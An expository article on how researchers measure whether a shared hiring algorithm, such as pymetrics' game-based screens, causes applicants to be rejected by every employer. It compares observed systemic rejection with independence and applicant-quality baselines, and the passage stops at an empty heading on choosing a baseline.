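# Measuring the effect of a shared hiring algorithm on applicant rejection: real applicants, synthetic applicants and the baseline of independent decisions

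## Rejection by every employer, and how it is counted

Many employers use software to sort job applications before a person reads any of them. Most buy it from vendors, and a handful of vendors serve a large part of the market. Someone who applies to several companies may therefore be screened repeatedly by the same vendor's algorithms. The literature calls this algorithmic monoculture. The concern is that if a shared algorithm rates an applicant poorly, every employer that uses it may reject them.

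Researchers have tried to measure the effect of a shared hiring algorithm by counting the applicants whom every employer rejected and comparing that count with the number they would expect if the employers had decided independently. The comparison is difficult because some applicants would be rejected by every employer even if each decision were a coin toss.

### From the applicant to the recruiter

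*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in detail. It draws on the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screens people with online games, for 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

An applicant applies for a position, meaning one job opening or job type at one employer. The employer sends the applicant to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. A model turns the record of play into a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a "recommend" and those who score below it get a "do not recommend". The employer then decides whom to interview. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

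Bommasani and colleagues count a "do not recommend" as a rejection, although it is only advice and the records do not show how often recruiters overruled it. They do so because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than people could feasibly read. They also cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools, where recruiters short-listed people from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time. Treating a low score as a rejection is therefore an assumption, which is reasonable for mass hiring but weaker elsewhere.

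For each client, pymetrics usually trains a separate classifier, using at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The client influences the classifier mainly by choosing those employees. But 12 of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's stored results for any further application within 330 days, so a poor performance carries over to applications to other clients during that period. In a few cases, two employers use the same model, and the applicant's two scores are identical. The term "shared algorithm" covers both a single screening model used by several employers and closely related models that one vendor supplies to them.

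Employers may end up with the same vendor because most lack the staff to build a screening model, and a vendor can spread the cost of one over many clients. Bommasani and colleagues note that in May 2023 more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used HireVue's algorithms, as did eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) calls such screens bottlenecks, the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's term for narrow places through which people must pass to reach an opportunity. In Fishkin's scheme, a bottleneck is more severe when it is stricter and when it affects more people and more opportunities. A vendor that signs up new clients therefore makes its screen more severe in this sense, even if it never changes the pass mark.

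### Why zero acceptances is a special number

Audits of hiring software normally examine one employer at a time, so they can't detect the effect of sharing an algorithm. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates, so each has an error rate of 20%, whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two, those candidates are left with no job, but if each company rejects a different pair, every candidate is still accepted by at least two companies.

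An applicant's first acceptance is usually worth far more than a second, because a person needs only one job. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Picking on the Same Person* that losing one opportunity among many need not harm anyone, but losing all of them does, because a person shut out of work altogether cannot take part in society as an equal. They concede that losing most opportunities may be harm enough. Researchers have nonetheless mostly studied rejection by every employer, which is the easiest case to define.

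Systemic rejection here means that an applicant was rejected from every position they applied to. In practice, this covers only positions in the data, so someone rejected by every pymetrics client they applied to may still have found work at a company that used another vendor or no vendor at all.

### Where the hypothesis came from

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, defined monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm, and modelled the harm it can do to employers. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or use a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but it is the same for both firms. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy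 at which each firm does better to use the vendor, whatever its rival does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own evaluators. This happens because the firm that hires second must take the runner-up on the shared ranking, which is subject to the same mistakes that affected the first hire, whereas its own evaluators would assess the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention that particular applicants might be "locked out of the market", but they treat that as a separate concern and do not model it.

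Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a hiring manager does not wrong an applicant merely by following an arbitrary rule, such as never interviewing people with a certain hobby. Other managers will have different arbitrary rules, but an algorithm that replaces a thousand managers applies the same ones to every applicant. It can acquire such a rule by accident, for example when a few employees from one college happen to have done badly in the training data and the model learns to mark down everyone who resembles them. For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem is the exclusion of applicants across a whole sector. That problem would remain even if the rule were sensible, but an arbitrary rule offers no justification for the exclusion.

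In one well-known case, employer after employer rejected Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Jain and colleagues list several names for the phenomenon, including Ifeoma Ajunwa's "algorithmic blackballing", Creel and Hellman's "systemic exclusion", and "outcome homogenization", from the 2022 paper *Picking on the Same Person*.

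Bommasani and colleagues widened monoculture to include systems that are similar without being identical. They proposed and tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that algorithms that share parts, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. The results were mixed. When they trained several prediction models on the same records, there were generally more people whom every model got wrong than when each model had its own records from the same source, although the individual models' error rates hardly differed. But image classifiers built on one shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) showed less of this overlap than classifiers trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of one narrow dataset. They also point out that hiring managers often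 agreed long before there were algorithms, because employers wanted similar things or held similar prejudices.

Hedden and Raghavan, the latter a co-author of the 2021 model, raise a more basic objection. If the number of jobs and the number of candidates are both fixed, the same number of people end up without a job however the firms choose. A person who comes second at one firm may well come first at the next, since the person hired has left the pool. In the smallest case they work through, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. A given candidate goes jobless in two of the six possible orders under one shared ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders under two separate rankings. If every order is equally likely, the risk is one in three either way.

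The argument is correct about jobs, but a screen with a fixed pass mark can pass everyone who scores above it. The number of people who fail every screen can therefore rise or fall with the overlap between screens, even if the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this matters much, because passing a screen is often of little use to someone who does not get the job, though it may give them confidence or some interview practice. A systemic rejection at the screening stage means that no recruiter is likely to have considered the person. A high rate of such rejections does not imply higher unemployment, though it may well change who is unemployed.

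### Real and synthetic applicants

To count systemic rejections, researchers need several outcomes for the same person, and a single employer has only its own. One source is the vendor, which stores the outcomes of real applicants, people who actually applied for jobs, across its clients. Another is the correspondence study, an experiment in which researchers send the résumés of synthetic applicants, people they have invented, to real job openings and record each callback, meaning an employer's attempt to get in touch. The 2026 study of pymetrics compares its 3.4 million real applicants with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Real applicants choose where to apply, and they bring applicant quality, meaning any lasting features that would make separate employers agree about them,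 whether or not those features predict job performance, whereas synthetic applicants have only the features that the researchers wrote down.

### The count and the independence baseline

The data form a table with one row for each applicant and one column for each position. A cell is 1 if the position's screen recommended the applicant and 0 if it rejected them. The average of a column is the position's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the screen recommended, and one minus that is its rejection rate. The sum of a row is the number of recommendations the applicant received. If the sum is zero, every screen rejected the applicant, which is called a systemic rejection.

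The systemic rejection rate is the share of applicants rejected by every employer they applied to, among those with a given number of applications. Researchers have to fix the number of applications because the rate depends heavily on it. For people who apply once, it is the ordinary rejection rate, and these people can make up most of a dataset. In the pymetrics records, 84% of applicants applied to a single position. The groups of interest are people who applied two, five or ten times, and these groups shrink quickly as the number of applications rises.

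A systemic rejection rate means little by itself. Strict screens produce many systemic rejections even when they have nothing in common, and lenient ones produce few. Toups and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate with a baseline that takes the strictness of each decision-maker as given and removes any connection between their decisions. For *k* positions with rejection rates r₁, r₂, and so on up to rₖ, the independence baseline is the product

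r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

Bommasani and colleagues explain the baseline with an example of three firms, X, Y and Z. The observed rate is how often all three reject a person who applied to each of them. The baseline is how often all three would reject if three people picked at random had applied, one to each firm. The firms are equally strict in both cases, and the only difference is whether they judge the same person or three different people.

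If every position rejects half its applicants and decides independently, the baseline is 50% for one application, 25% for two and about one in a thousand for ten. Independent decisions would therefore make the systemic rejection rate fall steeply as people apply more widely. If every position instead makes the same decision about each person, the rate stays at 50% however many applications people send. Real data should lie between these two curves, and the aim is to measure how far they are above the baseline.

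The same reasoning gives a prediction for every possible number of recommendations, including zero. The result is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials whose chances of success may differ. It can be computed one position at a time. The chance of having *t* recommendations after a new position is the chance of already having *t* and failing there, plus the chance of already having *t* − 1 and passing.

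### Three firms

Suppose three firms reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the firms decide independently, the share of applicants rejected by all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

The rest of the distribution comes from adding one firm at a time. The firm that rejects 40% leaves 40% of people with no recommendation and 60% with one. Adding the firm that rejects half changes the shares with zero, one and two recommendations to 20%, 50% and 30%. After adding the firm that rejects 60%, 38% of people have exactly one recommendation. Of these, 30% already had one and fail at this firm (50% × 0.6), and 8% had none and pass (20% × 0.4), with both figures given as shares of all people. The other shares follow in the same way.

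Now suppose the firms all buy the same ranking of applicants but use different cutoffs. The first rejects the bottom 40%, the second the bottom 50% and the third the bottom 60%. All three reject everyone in the bottom 40%.

| Recommendations received | Independent decisions | One shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | 38% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 40% |

No firm has become stricter. The average applicant receives 1.5 recommendations in both columns, and an auditor who checked each firm separately would find the same selection rates. But the share of applicants recommended by no firm has more than tripled, and so has the share recommended by every firm, so systemic rejection is part of a wider shift toward all-or-nothing outcomes.

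40% is also the maximum, because the share of people rejected by all three firms cannot exceed the share rejected by the most lenient firm. The minimum in this example is zero, because the firms could keep their rejection rates and still leave everybody with at least one recommendation. If the firms looked for different kinds of people, the share rejected by all three could therefore be lower than the 12% expected under independence.

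### Applicants who apply to different positions

Real applicants do not all apply to the same positions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compute a baseline for each person by multiplying the rejection rates at the positions that person chose, then average these baselines over everyone with the same number of applications. For the full distribution of the number of rejections, they average each person's Poisson-binomial distribution in the same way.

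Leaving out this step could make it seem that a shared algorithm had an effect when it had none. Suppose 100 people each apply to two positions that reject 40% and 50% of applicants, while another 100 each apply to two that reject 80% and 90%. If the decisions are independent, the expected number of systemic rejections is 20 in the first group and 72 in the second, or 46% overall. An analyst who squared the average rejection rate of the four positions, 65%, would expect only 42%. The four-point difference would then look like evidence of a shared algorithm, although it arises only because some people applied to positions with higher rejection rates.

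Averaging person by person removes that error, but it does not account for differences between people who apply to the same places, such as applicant quality. Independence is only the simplest null model, which is a statistical account of how much agreement to expect without the effect under study. In experiments on AI models, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) demonstrates that small changes to the null model can drastically change the conclusion about monoculture.

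### How large is an excess?

Researchers can report the gap between the observed rate and the baseline in several ways, and the choice can make the same gap look large or small. Suppose that 20% of applicants were rejected by all three of the firms above, against a baseline of 12%.

The simplest way to report the result is as a difference of eight percentage points. Among 1,000 applicants, that is 80 more rejected by every employer than expected.

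In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues instead used the ratio of the observed rate to the baseline, which here is 20/12, or about 1.67. A value of 1 means that the observed rate matches independence, values above 1 mean more systemic rejection than independence would produce, and 0 means no systemic rejection. When people apply to different places, the denominator is the average of their personal baselines. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to compare systems with different failure rates, and they thought the difference was less suited to this because it depends on the absolute level of those rates.

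The ratio also depends on those rates, however. If two positions each reject the same 10% of applicants, the baseline is 1%, the observed rate is 10% and the ratio is 10. If they each reject the same 90%, the baseline is 81%, the observed rate is 90% and the ratio is 1.11. In both cases the two positions make identical decisions and the difference is nine points, yet the first ratio is nine times the second. Where employers reject nearly everyone, the ratio cannot rise far above 1. It also grows with the number of applications. If every position rejects the same half of the applicants, the ratio is 2 for people who apply twice and 512 for people who apply ten times. Comparing ratios between a strict setting and a lenient one, or between two applications and ten, can therefore mislead.

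For just two positions, a familiar alternative is the correlation between their rejections, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss. It has the advantage of equalling 1 in both of the two-position examples just given. But it falls below 1 when two firms use the same ranking with different cut-offs, and is about 0.82 for the firms that reject 40% and 50% from one list. It also describes pairs of firms, whereas systemic rejection may involve ten. Another option is to state the excess as a share of the largest excess that the rejection rates allow. For the three firms that maximum is 28 points, so an excess of eight points is 29% of the way from independence to a single shared ranking.

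Finally, the chi-squared test assesses whether chance alone could have produced the gap. For each category, researchers square the difference between the observed number of people and the number expected under the baseline, then divide by the expected number. The statistic is the sum of the results. If the percentages stay the same, it grows in proportion to the number of applicants. Suppose the observed systemic rejection rate is 13% against a baseline of 12%. With 1,000 applicants the statistic is about 0.95, well below the 3.84 that researchers conventionally require before they rule out chance. With 100,000 applicants it is about 95, far above that threshold, although the excess is still one percentage point. The chi-squared statistic of 18,481 that Bommasani and colleagues report for the real applicants in the pymetrics data is therefore very strong evidence that the decisions depart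 from the independence baseline, but the number of people affected has to be calculated from the rates themselves.

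## What independent decisions by firms would look like

A gap between the observed systemic rejection rate and the independence baseline means that the firms' decisions are related, but not necessarily through a shared algorithm. Two firms that use different software, or none, and know nothing of each other's decisions may still reject many of the same people, because both see the same things about an applicant, such as a patchy work history.

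"Independent" can therefore mean two things. Decisions are independent outright if knowing one firm's decision does not help predict another's. They are conditionally independent if this holds only among applicants of the same kind. Firms that decide separately should make conditionally independent decisions. The baseline of multiplied rejection rates requires outright independence, which would normally hold only if applicants did not differ in ways that matter to more than one firm.

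### Two types of applicant

Suppose half of all applicants have a 70% chance of rejection at any firm and the other half have a 30% chance. Every firm then rejects half its applicants. The firms share no vendor, and an applicant's chance of rejection at one firm doesn't depend on what the other firms decide.

Someone who applies to four firms has a 0.7⁴, or 24.0%, chance of being rejected by all four if they are in the weaker half, and a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance if they are in the stronger half. The average across the two halves is 12.4%. The independence baseline is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so unconnected firms produce about twice as many systemic rejections as the baseline.

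This happens because a rejection is evidence about the applicant's type. One rejection raises the chance that the applicant belongs to the weaker half from 50% to 70%, and the chance that the next firm will also reject them from 50% to 58%.

| Applications | Independence baseline | Rejected by every firm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 29% | 4 points | 1.2 |
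| 4 | 6.25% | 12.4% | 6.2 points | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 points | 14 |

The ratio of the observed rate to the baseline rises from 2 at four applications to about 14 at ten, although the correlation between any two firms' rejections stays at 0.16. Almost everyone who still has no recommendation after several applications belongs to the weaker half. Each further application then multiplies the observed rate by about 0.7 and the baseline by 0.5, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.4. Ratios at different numbers of applications are therefore not comparable here either. The difference in percentage points has the same problem, because it rises and then falls.

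If each applicant applies to two firms and has the same chance of rejection, *q*, at both, the excess over the baseline exactly equals the variance of *q* across applicants. Here each type's *q* is 0.2 away from the average, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the four points in the table. Any variation in *q*, whatever its cause, raises systemic rejection above the baseline.

### Why separate firms agree

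Agreement between firms can have at least five causes. The simplest is the firms' rejection rates. If the same people apply to two firms and each firm rejects 90% of them, at least 80% are rejected by both. The independence baseline already accounts for this.

Applicant quality is the main alternative to a shared algorithm as an explanation for an excess. Real job seekers differ a good deal in their chances. *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* (Zuchuat, Lalive and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 600,000 applications by 15,000 unemployed people in Switzerland, who have to record each application and its outcome for the employment office. The chance that an application led to an interview fell markedly as people spent longer out of work. The decline was only about half as steep after controlling for each application's initial chances, based on what the employer could probably see. The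 rest of the decline occurred because the people with the best chances had tended to leave the sample.

This matters for any count that groups people by number of applications. People who applied ten times are likely to include many whom employers had already passed over, so they may be weaker on average than people who applied twice. Zuchuat and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to employers treating long unemployment as a bad sign. If they are right, an early rejection can help cause a later one, even at a firm that has no vendor in common with the first.

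A third source is fit for a type of job. Someone with no talent for selling who applies only for sales jobs may be rejected for all of them, even though a warehouse would have hired them. The sales employers would all reject this person even if they didn't generally agree about applicants.

Reusing a stored test result also links an applicant's rejections across firms. If someone plays pymetrics' games badly because of a cold, the stored result counts against them at other clients too. With a fresh test at each firm, bad luck at one would not affect the others. Reusing the result would link rejections even if each client had a completely different model.

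Finally, firms may reuse one model, or closely related ones. Whatever the model gets wrong about a person, it gets wrong for every client.

When the aim is to isolate the algorithm's effect, a null model may account for rejection rates, applicant quality and fit, because all three would exist without a common vendor. If it also accounted for reused test results and reused models, it would hide part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The distinction is harder to draw for a particular person, because the same score can reflect either applicant quality or the algorithm. Suppose an applicant scores poorly because they react slowly in a game. The low score reflects applicant quality if separate employers would also have marked them down for slowness, however they noticed it, but it is an effect of the algorithm if only the vendor's clients hold it against them.

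### Adding applicant quality to the null model

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan added something very like applicant quality to the null model and measured how much agreement remained. Their data come from AI models answering test questions, but the problem has the same structure as hiring, with questions in place of applicants and AI models in place of firms.

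Their tool is item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. A raw exam mark cannot distinguish an able pupil from an easy paper. Item response theory separates the two by giving each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimating both from the full table of right and wrong answers. In the version that Jo, Garg and Raghavan use, the chance that AI model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

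Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, and dᵢ measures how easy the question is. The question's discrimination, aᵢ, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

In hiring, a recommendation takes the place of a correct answer, so θⱼ is the leniency of a firm, dᵢ is the quality of an applicant, and aᵢ is how much that applicant's chances depend on the firm's leniency. The two types of applicant above are a special case in which every firm has a leniency of 0. Applicants with a quality of −0.52 then get a recommendation 30% of the time, and those with a quality of +0.52 get one 70% of the time. If aᵢ is 1, a firm with a leniency of 0.5 would recommend 49% of the first type and 85% of the second.

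Once these numbers are fixed, item response theory treats every answer as an independent draw. Jo, Garg and Raghavan therefore subtract the predicted chance of a correct answer from each actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and correlate the differences for each pair of AI models. A correlation well above zero means that the two models agree more than their abilities and the difficulty of the questions would predict.

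They tried this on two collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 72 language models on 14,042 questions and the other 451 mostly open-weight models on 11,994 harder questions. For each collection they compared four null models. One, from Elliot Kim and colleagues, assumes that two language models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer only by chance. Another, from Shashwat Goel and colleagues, allows for the language models' accuracy. The other two are versions of item response theory, one with all questions equally difficult and one with difficulty that varies.

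Under the three null models that ignored difficulty, the AI models appeared strongly correlated. When the null model let difficulty vary between questions, the correlations became much weaker, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. AI models getting easy questions right and hard ones wrong could explain much of what had looked like monoculture.

An analyst who multiplies firms' rejection rates makes the same simplification as one who allows only for accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues use this simpler kind of baseline when they report that 4% of people with ten applications failed at every position, more than chance would predict. Some of the excess would probably disappear if the baseline allowed for applicant quality, but the language-model results don't show how much.

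Hiring data also contain far fewer decisions per person. In these experiments, 72 or 451 models answered each question, whereas most applicants in the pymetrics records have a single outcome. One or two decisions are too few to estimate a person's quality. With two applications per person, an analyst can estimate at most the average and spread of rejection chances across applicants, and only by assuming that all agreement between decisions comes from differences among the applicants. Estimating anything more detailed requires outside information, such as work history.

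### A rich enough null model explains everything

A null model can allow for too many differences between applicants. Jo, Garg and Raghavan prove that for any pattern of agreement, there is a null model under which the decisions are conditionally independent.

Three firms can produce eight patterns of acceptance and rejection for one person, and *m* firms can produce 2ᵐ. A null model can have one type of applicant for each pattern, such as "people whom X and Y reject and Z accepts". The type determines every decision, so once it is known, no firm's decision adds information about another's. If each type is as common as its pattern in the data, the null model reproduces the data exactly and leaves no excess to explain.

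These types are contrived, but plausible ones can produce the same result. Suppose every firm rejects half its applicants. For 16% of people, a shared model makes a single coin-toss decision that applies at every firm. For the other 84%, each firm tosses its own coin. Among people who apply to ten firms, 8.1% are rejected by all ten.

Now remove the shared model. Suppose instead that 8% of people are so weak that every firm would reject them, 8% are so strong that every firm would accept them, and the remaining 84% have an even chance at each firm. The results are identical for any number of applications, so no statistical test on the table of outcomes could tell the two worlds apart. Yet in one of them the shared algorithm is responsible for nearly all the systemic rejections, and in the other there is no shared algorithm. (The correlation between two firms is again 0.16, as it was with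 the 70% and 30% types, although only 1.4% of those applicants failed at all ten firms. Correlations between pairs don't determine the systemic rejection rate.)

The problem also appears gradually as a null model becomes more flexible. Jo, Garg and Raghavan let their null model describe each AI model by several abilities instead of one, such as algebra and history, and increased the number step by step to 64. The leftover correlations shrank toward zero. They prove that this must happen whenever successive null models fit the data more and more closely without limit. In hiring, finding no excess under a very flexible model of applicants is therefore weak evidence that the shared algorithm is harmless, and the best-fitting null model is not necessarily the right one.

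### Which firms are in the data

The second experiment in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* matters more for studies of a single vendor. The researchers trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Of these, 40 were random forests (which combine many decision trees), 15 were neural networks and two were logistic regressions. They then estimated how difficult each question was using only the random forests.

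The researchers found almost no correlation between random forests beyond what difficulty explained, although models with so much in common would be expected to make similar mistakes. This was because the estimates of difficulty now reflected only what was difficult for random forests, so a person whom all of them misjudged counted as a hard case. As the researchers added the other kinds of model, and finally 25 artificial ones that succeeded or failed independently, the estimates of difficulty became more general and the correlation among the random forests emerged. They saw a similar pattern when they began with OpenAI's language models and added those of other companies.

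Pymetrics clients are in the same position as the random forests. If researchers estimated applicant quality only from those clients' decisions, they would rate a person whom the vendor's models consistently underrate as a weak applicant, and so mistake the effect of the shared algorithm for low quality. The correction has to use outside information, such as the decisions of firms that use another vendor or rely on recruiters.

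Jo, Garg and Raghavan also show mathematically why variety helps. Nearby estimates of ability and difficulty that reproduce the fitted probabilities to within a small error ε differ from an exact solution by at most a constant times ε/√h, where *h* measures how much questions and models vary in the direction in which they vary least. If *h* falls to a quarter of its value, the bound doubles. When the firms in a dataset are nearly alike, very different estimates of applicant quality may therefore fit almost equally well.

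They advise analysts to begin by justifying their choice of population and their set of reasonable null models. They say the null models should come from a theory of how the decisions arise, which should specify which kinds of agreement are expected and which are being studied. The analyst should then measure the excess under each null model. A conclusion that holds under all of them is defensible, and one that doesn't needs further diagnosis.

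In an example from their own data, they fitted two abilities per AI model instead of one. Among the 451 models, this produced two clusters that did not correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects. The clusters corresponded better to who had built the models and which family they belonged to. The researchers concluded that the second ability reflected the models' common origin, that the null model should not include it, and that some monoculture was present. Among the 72 models, the abilities fell along a single line that tracked accuracy. This left the question open, since the models may have been too similar for any other pattern to appear.

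The hiring version of this diagnostic would estimate two numbers for each firm from its decisions and check which firms cluster together. If sales employers cluster together whatever software they use, the second number probably reflects fit, and a null model may account for it. If firms cluster by vendor, the second number probably reflects the algorithm. The test needs data on applicants who have applied to firms using different vendors, which one vendor's records cannot provide.

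### The argument for plain independence

Toups and colleagues considered correcting for difficulty but decided against it in their main analysis. They argue that difficulty depends on the observer. An image that is hard for one class of models may be easy for another, or for people, so a baseline that corrects for difficulty relies on one group's view of which cases are hard. Plain independence involves no judgement about whether it is reasonable for every system to fail on the same case. They illustrate this with photographs of faces whose expressions three commercial services had all misread but the researchers had no trouble labelling.

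This objection may be even stronger in hiring. If most employers dislike gaps in a work history, a null model that adjusts for applicant quality will treat the resulting rejections as expected, even if people with gaps do the job just as well. Toups and colleagues add that the harm does not depend on the cause. A person rejected by every firm is out of work whether the firms use the same algorithm or share the same prejudice.

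That is a good reason to count systemic rejections, but it does not help to explain them. If the harm is the same whatever the cause, only the number of people affected matters, and counting them requires no baseline. A baseline is needed to estimate how many of those people would have had a better result if the firms had used different vendors, because the answer depends on the cause. Plain independence is also not neutral in every respect. It lets researchers avoid judging which applicants are hard to place, but it predicts outcomes as if no applicant were hard to place.

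### Hard cases and skin lesions

In an appendix, Toups and colleagues test how far the difficulty of the examples could account for their results. Their main data cover 11 collections of images, text and speech, each classified by three commercial AI services between 2020 and 2022. On one collection of spoken digits, the services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures had been independent.

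In their alternative baseline, a share α of cases is hard and the rest are easy. A service with an overall failure rate of *f* fails at a rate of (1 + Δ)*f* on hard cases and (1 − αΔ/(1 − α))*f* on easy ones, which keeps the average at *f*. Services fail independently within each group. For example, if α is 25% and Δ is 2.5, a service that fails 20% of the time overall fails on 70% of hard cases and about 3% of easy ones.

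To match the actual results, α usually had to be 0.2 or 0.3, and Δ ranged from about 1 to 4. Roughly a quarter of the cases would need to be about 3.5 times as hard as the average. The researchers consider these values quite extreme and conclude that difficulty is only part of the explanation. They also point out that the model assumes all the services find the same cases hard, which could itself result from building them in similar ways.

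The example of 70% and 30% rejection chances is the same model with α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, so even modest differences between applicants can double the systemic rejection rate at four applications. Δ cannot be very large where rejection is common, because nobody's chance of rejection can exceed 100%. Pymetrics' models reject about 42% of a position's applicants on average, which limits Δ to at most 1.4.

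In one of the 11 collections, ten people had labelled the expression on each face, which allows a separate check on whether ambiguous faces explain the joint failures. All three services failed more often on faces that the labellers disagreed about. But there were more joint failures than independence predicts even where the labellers agreed, so ambiguity visible to humans cannot fully explain the excess. Measured as a difference from the baseline, the effect grew with disagreement, but measured as a ratio, it was largest where disagreement was low.

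Toups and colleagues also compared machines with people, using 656 images of skin lesions that had been biopsied to determine whether they were malignant. Two AI models and two board-certified dermatologists classified every image. Both pairs agreed more than they would have if their decisions were independent, and the dermatologists agreed more than the models did. The dermatologists were both right on 356 images and both wrong on 155 (23.6%). They made 455 errors in total, so if their errors were independent, they would both have been wrong on at most 12% of the images.

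People who make decisions separately may still agree, so zero agreement is a poor default assumption about human judgement. Two dermatologists, for example, have similar training and look for similar signs.

On the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, the models' results matched the independence baseline almost exactly. On the 155 that both got wrong, the models failed together more often than the baseline predicted, but they also succeeded together more often, which the researchers could not explain. They warn against generalising from two doctors and so few images. Still, the comparison shows a way around the problem of one vendor's records, because it measures difficulty by the results of human judges who had no part in the models' decisions.

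### How far human recruiters agree

The evidence is patchy, but it suggests that recruiters agree about applicants to a limited extent. If they hardly ever agreed, a null model would have little applicant quality to account for, and plain independence would fairly describe hiring without algorithms.

Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, describe an experiment in which 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 résumés of real engineers who were looking for work. The recruiters would have interviewed 62% of them. Nearly 500 résumés went to more than one recruiter, and two recruiters picked at random gave the same answer 64% of the time. This is not far above the roughly 53% agreement expected by chance if each recruiter said yes to 62% of résumés at random (0.62² + 0.38²).

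Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Here it is (64 − 53)/(100 − 53), or about 0.24. For two recruiters who say yes equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their decisions, so these recruiters agreed somewhat more than the firms in the two-type example.

The recruiters may have agreed on things that had little to do with ability. Their decisions matched the engineers' results in a practice technical interview only 55% of the time. They mostly cited missing skills as the reason for rejection, but the best predictor of rejection was a résumé that listed no well-known technology company. Having worked at such a company still counts as applicant quality, which need not predict performance.

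Kickresume, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found more agreement in a smaller test. It gave six recruiters the same 100 pairs of a résumé and a job advertisement and asked whether the candidate suited the job. Kappa between two recruiters ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 and averaged 0.49. Any obvious mismatches among the pairs would have raised these figures, because recruiters easily agree on those. Recruiters also sometimes contradicted their own earlier judgments when they unknowingly saw the same pair again, and they repeated rejections more reliably than approvals.

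Even modest agreement between recruiters can greatly increase the share of people who are rejected everywhere they apply. Suppose firms reject half their applicants, and people again come in two equally common types. To produce a kappa of 0.24, the types need rejection chances of about 74% and 26%, and about 2.5% of people would then be rejected by all ten of ten separate recruiters. For a kappa of 0.49, the chances are 85% and 15%, and almost 10% of people would be rejected by all ten. The independence baseline is 0.1%. Other distributions of quality would give other figures, but human recruiters with no contact with each other could plausibly exceed the baseline many times over.

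The recruiters in these experiments knew they were taking part in a study. Medical school interviews show how real institutions judge the same real applicants. *Reliability of Multiple Mini-Interviews and traditional interviews within and between institutions* (Jerant, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,993 applicants interviewed at five public medical schools in California, about a third of them at more than one. Three schools held traditional unstructured interviews. The other two sent applicants through seven or ten short stations, where different raters scored them on a structured form. After adjustment for grades and background, the correlation between schools' scores for the same person was 0.27 for the unstructured interviews and 0.47 for the stations.

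Part of the agreement between the two station schools seems to come from the method itself, not just from seven or ten raters measuring a person more precisely than two. If both formats measured the same quality and the stations only did so with less noise, scores at a station school and at an unstructured school should correlate at about 0.36. The six such correlations that Jerant and colleagues report average just over 0.25. Both station schools had adapted most of their stations from commercially marketed material, so they roughly resemble two firms that use the same vendor, with human raters instead of an algorithm. However, there were only two such schools, and the correlations cover only people whom both schools in a pair had chosen to interview.

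People with a similar background also seem to agree more. In a study from the collection *Dedicated Poster Abstracts*, two faculty members and two residents (doctors in specialist training) scored all 103 applications to one residency programme. The consistency of their scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 between raters of the same rank and 0.58 across ranks.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Recruiters' Inferences of Applicant Personality Based on Resume Screening*, Cole, Feild and colleagues (2009) found that 244 recruiters agreed little about the personalities of entry-level applicants whose résumés they read. If recruiters barely agree about the kind of traits that pymetrics' games are meant to measure, the baseline of human agreement for that part of the decision would be low, and a shared test could create agreement where there had been little.

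### Choosing a baseline

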